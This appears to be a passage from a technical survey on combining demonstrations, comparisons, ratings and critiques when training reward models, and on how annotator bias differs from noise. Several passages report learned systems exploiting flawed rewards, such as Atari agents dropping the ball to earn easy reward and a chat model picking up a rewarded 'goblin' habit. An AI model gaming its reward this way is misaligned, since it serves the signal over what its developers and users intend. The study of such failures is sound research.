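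Unbiased sources can conflict if they contain the same two groups in different proportions. If 70 per cent of the paid workers like long answers but only 30 per cent of the experts do, the workers' log-odds are +0.37 and the experts' are −0.37. Neither source is biased, so subtracting a bias from either would be a mistake. The team should estimate the reward separately for people who like long answers and people who don't, and then decide whether to weight the two groups by their share of the users or to give different users different styles of answer.

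Asking each person the same question twice helps to separate disagreement from noise. If everyone were indifferent and chose at random, a person's two answers would agree half of the time. With the two groups above, they would agree 61 per cent of the time. A careless habit of picking the longer answer would also raise agreement above half, so people should make the repeated judgements carefully.

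Movva and colleagues measured real disagreement in Community Alignment, a data set that identifies its annotators. They estimated each annotator's preference and pooled the estimates in a meta-analysis, where τ measures the spread between people. Most annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but τ was 0.42, nearly twice the value for any other feature, and an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. A reward function fitted to everyone would treat those people's choices as errors.

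The groups can be separated only if they judged similar questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that in HH-RLHF, the type of prompt is perfectly correlated with the annotator's objective (helpfulness or harmlessness). The data alone therefore can't show how someone seeking helpful answers would judge prompts meant to test harmlessness. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes research that, for this reason, replaces the single universal reward function with alternatives such as a distribution of rewards.

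### How a missed bias appears after training

If a bias passes all of these checks, training can make it much more visible. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as in DPO, the best possible model writes an answer *y* with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a long and a short answer are equally good, but the reward for the long one is 0.30 too high. An annotator with a bias of that size would choose the long answer 57% of the time instead of 50%. With β = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer would come to favor the long one 95 to 5.

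A reward model can also acquire a bias that the averages in its training data don't show. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained one on comparisons in which the winning texts averaged 623 tokens and the losing texts 707. On a separate test, its scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length, though some of the longer answers may have been better. In another experiment, they added pairs that favoured a bold answer over an identical plain one, making up 0.7 per cent of the total. The resulting model chose bold text 89 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained without the added formatting pairs. A team should therefore test the finished reward model as well as the feedback.

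OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a bias that reached the public. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent. The company was not especially alarmed until a later model mentioned such creatures even more often. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 per cent of the answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per answer for them as for everyone else.

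The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2 per cent of the data sets it audited, the signal gave higher scores to answers containing those words. OpenAI does not say whether the signal was based on human judgements. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data reinforced the habit.

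OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding assistant to stop it from mentioning the creatures. OpenAI's audit compared answers to the same task. A team worried about length could do the same by scoring a concise and a padded version of each answer before training starts.

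## How published methods weight their sources

Researchers have been combining several kinds of human feedback since at least 2018, first in games and robotics and later in language models. Five questions show how much of the pooling task a method covers:

1. Does it set a separate noise level for each source?
2. Does it give a source's bias a direction?
3. Can it discount a source?
4. Does it test whether the sources conflict?
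5. Does it use an anchor sample?

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained neural networks to play nine video games without showing them the score. A network first learns to imitate recordings of an expert player. It then plays the game, and an annotator compares pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The first network trains to earn more of the predicted reward, the annotator compares new clips, and the cycle repeats 500 times. In most runs the annotator was a program that compared clips using the game's true score, but some runs used human contractors.

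The comparisons shape the reward model, while the demonstrations act directly on the player, which minimizes

$$J = J_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_2 J_{\text{expert}} + \lambda_3 J_{\text{size}}$$

The first term measures how badly the player's forecasts fit the predicted rewards. The second grows when the player doesn't value the expert's action clearly above the alternatives, and the third penalizes large network weights. Ibarz and colleagues set λ₂ to 1 in every game. λ₂ works like a discount on the demonstrations, but it isn't strictly the power in a power prior because $J_{\text{expert}}$ is not a log-likelihood.

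In one variant, the demonstrations also train the reward model. A program pairs clips from the player's first games with random clips from the expert and labels the expert's clip as better. The longest schedule has 1,000 of these automatic comparisons and 6,800 ordinary ones, 500 of which come at the start. Since all labels count equally, the automatic ones make up two thirds of the data at first and 13 per cent by the end. The collection schedule determines these shares, regardless of how good the expert was.

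The method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games with only about 1,000 comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

Demonstrations lowered scores when the expert played badly. In Enduro, a racing game, the expert averaged 641 points. Players trained on comparisons alone reached about 1,600, but those that also had demonstrations and automatic labels reached about 1,200. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the expert term during training, which improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The right discount therefore depends on how good the demonstrations are for the task, so a single schedule cannot suit all games.

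For noise, the reward model assumes that annotators answer at random 10 per cent of the time:

$$P_e(A \succ B) = 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

This limits the damage from a careless click, because one label can shift the odds between two reward functions by at most a factor of 19. It suits random mistakes, which affected 5 to 10 per cent of the human annotators' labels. But the annotators also had consistent biases. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the player could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, although deaths don't lower the game's score, and the player became passive. Human labels gave clearly worse results than simulated ones in these three games, though random mistakes also contributed in Montezuma's Revenge.

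### Demonstrations as a prior for chosen questions

DemPref, a method for robots from Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, uses demonstrations to form a first impression of the reward and then refines it with comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, ω·Φ, such as a robot arm's height and its distance from an obstacle. After the demonstrations *d*, the robot's belief about the weights ω is

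$$b_0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D\ \omega \cdot \sum_d \Phi(d)\Big)\, P(\omega)$$

where *P*(ω) is its belief before any feedback and $\beta_D$ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The robot then shows the person two movements, asks which is better, multiplies its belief by the probability of the answer, and repeats.

The method picks the question with the largest expected information gain, which is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. A self-driving car's question about whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour would have almost no value, because the passenger couldn't answer it with confidence. Choosing questions this way accounts for noise in the comparisons before the robot collects them.

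The formula for $b_0$ leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, which also depends on ω. Without it, halving $\beta_D$ is the same as raising the demonstrations' term to the power of one half, so the coefficient also serves as the discount in a power prior. The omission also means that adding the same constant to a feature of every behaviour changes the robot's belief, although it could not change anyone's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues chose $\beta_D$ by hand, setting it to 0.2 in one experiment.

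In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and ten comparisons recovered the reward weights as well as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons alone. Two more demonstrations helped in a lunar landing game, but with a simulated robot arm, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are hard to produce for the arm, and that adding poor ones concentrates the belief further from the truth. This is the same weakness as a fixed discount on a growing source, because $\beta_D$ stays fixed while the sum over demonstrations grows.

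Fifteen people then taught a real arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the arm did the task better with DemPref and preferred to use DemPref again (both p < 0.05), but did not find it significantly easier. Many had trouble steering the arm from a keyboard. The results support adding comparisons to poor demonstrations, but they can't establish whether DemPref weighted the two kinds of feedback well, because the amount of feedback also differed.

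Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last, since the robot can use them to choose better questions. The proof works for one question, but for several it assumes that picking the best question at each step produces the best sequence, which is not guaranteed. In simulations, putting the demonstration first gave slightly better results. Ghosal and colleagues advise against always starting with demonstrations. Their advice is compatible with the theorem, which assumes that the team will collect both kinds of feedback anyway and has the right model of the demonstrator.

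A known bias could go into this prior. Bıyık and colleagues cite a finding that people want a self-driving car to be more timid than their own driving, so driving demonstrations are biased toward driving that is too aggressive. As an invented example, suppose the estimated preferred merging speed is 30 miles an hour from demonstrations and 25 from comparisons, each with a standard error of 2. Inverse-variance weighting gives 27.5. If past studies showed that people drive 4 miles an hour faster than they like to be driven, with a standard deviation of 2, the bias-adjusted estimate would be 25.3. DemPref makes no such adjustment.

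### One loss for demonstrations, corrections and rankings

DemPref needs a list of the relevant features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, dispense with the list by using a neural network as the reward function. They turn every kind of feedback into comparisons:

- For a demonstration, a program makes randomly altered copies of the movement and labels the original as better than each copy.
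- For a correction, the new movement beats both the robot's original one and altered copies of the correction.
- For a ranking, each movement beats those that the person placed below it.

The network learns from the sum of the three Bradley–Terry losses:

$$L = L_{\text{demonstrations}} + L_{\text{corrections}} + L_{\text{rankings}}$$

The sum has no explicit coefficients, so the number of comparisons from each kind of feedback acts as its weight. Mehta and Losey choose these numbers so that all kinds have equal importance, which is similar to dividing each source's loss by its number of labels. This choice also hides how little feedback people gave. If a program makes 50 copies of one demonstration, the network receives 50 agreeing labels that all come from a single human act.

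In a simulation with 15 artificial teachers and two tasks, the robot received six pieces of feedback. Two of each of the three kinds led to better movements than six of one kind or three each of two kinds (p < 0.05). Timing also affected the results, because the robot updated its reward after each correction but received the initial demonstrations all at once.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to carry a cup close to a table, to keep its distance from a person, or to scoop and pour, with five people per task. After six pieces of feedback, the method did better than a version of the Atari method on the table and pouring tasks, and better than all three other methods on the distance task. Having so little feedback put the Atari method at a disadvantage, since it normally learns from a thousand or more comparisons.

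Mehta and Losey's direct test against DemPref is more informative about pooling. They simulated 500 people who cared about three features, each of whom gave one demonstration and ten comparisons. DemPref did better than the neural network when it was given all three features. But when one was left out, DemPref got worse as comparisons were added, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. The bias terms proposed earlier for length and headings have the same risk, since a feature missing from the list can distort the estimates for those on it.

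Equal weights don't correct the error when all of a person's demonstrations err the same way. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short. About half of the random copies would move the arm a little further in the right direction, but the program would label them as worse. The same person could still correctly compare two movements that reach the far side. Mehta and Losey therefore suggest, as future work, a method that learns the reward while identifying which kinds of feedback are biased.

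### Averaging six simulated kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues covered the widest range of feedback, with six kinds in ten simulated environments. Six of the environments have bodies that walk, run or swim, one has a robot arm, and three involve driving. For each environment, they generated five data sets, each containing 10,000 stretches of behaviour up to 50 steps long from both skilled and unskilled agents.

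| Kind | How the program generates it | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts total rewards into ten levels | To predict the level |
| Comparison | Prefers the stretch with more reward, leaving out close calls | To rank the better stretch higher |
| Demonstration | Has trained expert agents act and keeps the best run | To rank it above random behaviour |
| Correction | Pairs a stretch with a better expert run from the same start | To rank the expert run higher |
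| Description | Gives the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | To predict the average |
| Descriptive preference | Prefers the group with the higher average | To rank that group higher |

Metz and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of feedback and then trained agents on each model's rewards. The two descriptive kinds generally did best, but demonstrations did better in the swimming task. When random errors were added, the descriptive models lost the least accuracy, and the models for ratings and comparisons lost more. Noise therefore affects accuracy more for some kinds than for others, which is a reason to give each kind its own noise level.

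To combine the models, they first averaged all six predictions with equal weights. Their second version gives more weight to models that are more certain:

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{\sum_k \hat r_k(x)/u_k(x)}{\sum_k 1/u_k(x)}$$

Each reward model is a small ensemble of partly overlapping networks trained on the same feedback. The uncertainty $u_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of their predictions for behaviour *x*. The weights can therefore vary between behaviours, which a single discount for each source does not allow.

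In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged figure learns to run, the combined model matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single kind. Metz and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated. The quality of the experts may also have varied more in Walker2d, where the four experts behind the demonstrations scored between about 3,700 and 5,900 points, compared with 5,100 to 5,500 in HalfCheetah.

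The six models are also not fully independent. The demonstrations and corrections come from the same expert runs, and the ratings and comparisons come from the same total rewards. An error in an expert's behaviour therefore appears in two of the six models, and averaging cannot remove it.

Leaving out a bad source worked better than averaging it in. In early trials on HalfCheetah with five kinds of feedback, every pair that excluded corrections, the worst performer, did better than either member alone. Combinations of three kinds also improved when they excluded corrections. Excluding a source gives it a weight of zero. But Metz and colleagues identified corrections as the worst source by measuring every agent against the true reward, which nobody has when the feedback comes from people. A team without it would need an anchor sample to make the same choice.

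In these early trials, they also rescaled each model's predictions to the same mean and spread before averaging. Some rescaling is necessary because the size of a learned reward depends on β. However, this method makes the predictions of a model that has learned almost nothing vary as much as those of a good model.

### Why inverse-uncertainty weights favour a precise but biased source

Networks trained on the same feedback disagree when the data are scarce, noisy or unlike the behaviour in question. A bias that runs through the whole source doesn't cause disagreement, because every network learns it. If hurried workers favour long answers, all the networks in the ensemble will rate long answers more highly. As the workers supply more labels, the networks agree more closely, $u_k$ falls, and the biased source gets more weight.

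The earlier estimates of the reward for 100 extra words show the size of the effect: 0.60 from the comparisons (standard error 0.10), 0.20 from the demonstrations (0.20) and 0.10 from the corrections (0.25). If the ensembles' disagreement matched these standard errors, the results would be:

| Weighting | Pooled estimate | With 100 times as many comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.30 |
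| One over the uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| One over the variance | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Bias-adjusted | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Equal weighting comes closest to the bias-adjusted result because the largest source gets no extra weight for its size. However, the estimate then depends on how the team counts its sources. If the team bought a second batch of comparisons with the same bias and counted it as a separate source, the equal-weight estimate would rise from 0.30 to 0.38.

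The team could repair the uncertainty weights by subtracting each source's expected bias $\mu_k$ from its prediction and replacing $u_k$ with $\sqrt{u_k^2 + \sigma_k^2}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the bias. With the assessors' ranges, the pooled estimate would be 0.22. Metz and colleagues did not test this proposal, and the random errors in their simulations would not have shown why it is needed.

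### Ratings, preferences and critiques in language models

Developers of language models often train on one kind of feedback and then on another. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds, ratings and preferences, collected on the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, chose the better one, stated how strongly they preferred it and wrote down why.

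The strength of a preference correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). Preferences still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of pairs with the same rating.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from a language model with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to pick the better of two answers:

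| Training feedback | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences by direction only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| The same model after extrapolation | 94.1 |

The strength weighting multiplies the loss for a pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the annotators found one answer slightly better, better or much better. The multiplier reflects how large a difference the annotators saw, not how much the team trusts them.

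Training in sequence has no explicit mixing weight. The first stage works somewhat like a prior, and its influence depends on how far the second stage moves the network, which depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Extrapolation moves the network further in the direction the second stage moved it. Wang and colleagues chose its strength, 1.52, after trying nearly 30 values.

The gain from combining ratings and preferences is small. A score near 93 per cent on this many tasks has a standard error of roughly half a point, although testing both models on the same tasks makes the estimate of their difference more precise. Only one of the three ways of adding preferences beat the model trained on ratings alone. The last 0.4 points could come partly from the search over values, if that search used the same benchmark.

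Training on written critiques lowered scores. Models that learned to write a justification before choosing an answer scored 88.1 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for those that learned only to name the better answer. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations, and that more structured critiques might work better.

They also filtered the labels, dropping pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference overall. This raised a standard measure of agreement (a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) from 0.49 to 0.88. Filtering this way removes noisy labels but keeps those affected by a bias that the annotators share. Annotators may have shared a bias towards the second answer, which they preferred in 41.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 36.5 per cent for the first (a difference of 0.13 in log-odds). This may not be a bias,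 because the ratings favoured the second answer by a similar margin and stronger models may have written more of the second answers. For the models that write justifications, Wang and colleagues added a copy of each pair in reverse order, which cancels any preference for one position.

Other projects keep the kinds of feedback separate. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), three to five annotators per task wrote critiques of an answer, and other annotators edited the answer in response. One model is trained on the critiques and another on the edits, and together they improve answers as users request them. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes similar critic models that learn from written feedback to judge answers and suggest changes. Separate models need no mixing weight, but a bias can still pass from one to the next. If the critics tend to ask for more detail, the editors will add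 it, and both models will learn to lengthen answers. A team that later pooled these critiques and edits as independent sources would count the critics' judgement twice.

### The case for simple mixing

Developers can reasonably add up losses or train in stages without modelling bias, because a large network can learn patterns that a short list of features leaves out. The neural reward function did better than DemPref in the test with the missing feature, which supports this. A network can also learn that users want long answers to some questions and short answers to others. But if all annotators share a bias, the learned reward will include it, even if the network's input includes the source of each label.

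Tuning is a better defence. A developer can try several mixtures and keep the one that works best on held-out tasks, without having to separate noise, correlation and bias. If the held-out labels come from a trusted source, they serve as an anchor sample. However, the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of sources. Testing five weights per source, with one source's weight fixed at 1, takes 25 runs for three sources and 3,125 for six. Testing the reward model alone takes less compute but may be misleading. In the experiments by Metz and colleagues, a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the trained agent performed.

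The held-out labels may also share a bias with one of the sources. On the hardest chat tasks in RewardBench, the Skywork-Reward model beat the best model from Wang and colleagues by 91.4 to 85.7 per cent. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the subsets labelled by humans, but 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork-Reward did so well on the GPT-4 subsets because its training data included judgements by GPT-4. A developer who tuned mixing weights on such a benchmark would tend to favour whichever source agrees with GPT-4.

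Continuing to collect feedback during training can correct some errors without any model of bias. Ibarz and colleagues found that players persistently exploited loopholes in the reward only when the reward model was frozen. Annotators who kept comparing new clips could mark down exploits as they appeared. This works for errors that annotators recognize, but the annotators in Pong wanted the player to hit the ball, so more of their comparisons would have strengthened that bias.

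Perhaps the best argument for simple mixing is that teams rarely have bias estimates they can trust, and subtracting a bad estimate can make a source less accurate. If a source's true bias is *b* and the team subtracts *g*, the error shrinks only when *g* has the same sign as *b* and is less than twice as large. In the length example, the assessors put the comparisons' bias at 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Those figures imply a 23 per cent chance that the true bias is below 0.15, in which case subtracting 0.30 would make that source worse. The subtraction will therefore probably help, but simple mixing also carries a risk because it assumes an expected bias of zero.

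### Answers to the five questions

Most methods that combine kinds of feedback can give a source less weight, but nearly all don't account for the direction of its bias. Some methods solve single parts of the problem. Ghosal and colleagues fit a separate β for each kind of feedback, and Debiased DPO uses an anchor sample to correct AI labels.

| Method | Separate noise levels | Direction of bias | Discount for a source | Test for conflict | Anchor sample |
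|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | No; one fixed error rate for all comparisons | No | Yes, through the weight of the expert term | No | No |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Yes, by hand | No | Yes, through $\beta_D$ | No | No |
| Mehta and Losey | No | No | Yes, through the number of comparisons | No | No |
| Metz and colleagues, equal weights | No | No | No, except by leaving a source out | Partly, through correlations between reward models | No |
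| Metz and colleagues, uncertainty weights | Yes, from disagreement between networks | No | Yes, automatically | Partly, through correlations between reward models | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No; they drop disputed pairs | Only for the order of answers, in one type of model | Indirectly, through the second stage and extrapolation | Partly, through the correlation of ratings and preferences | No |
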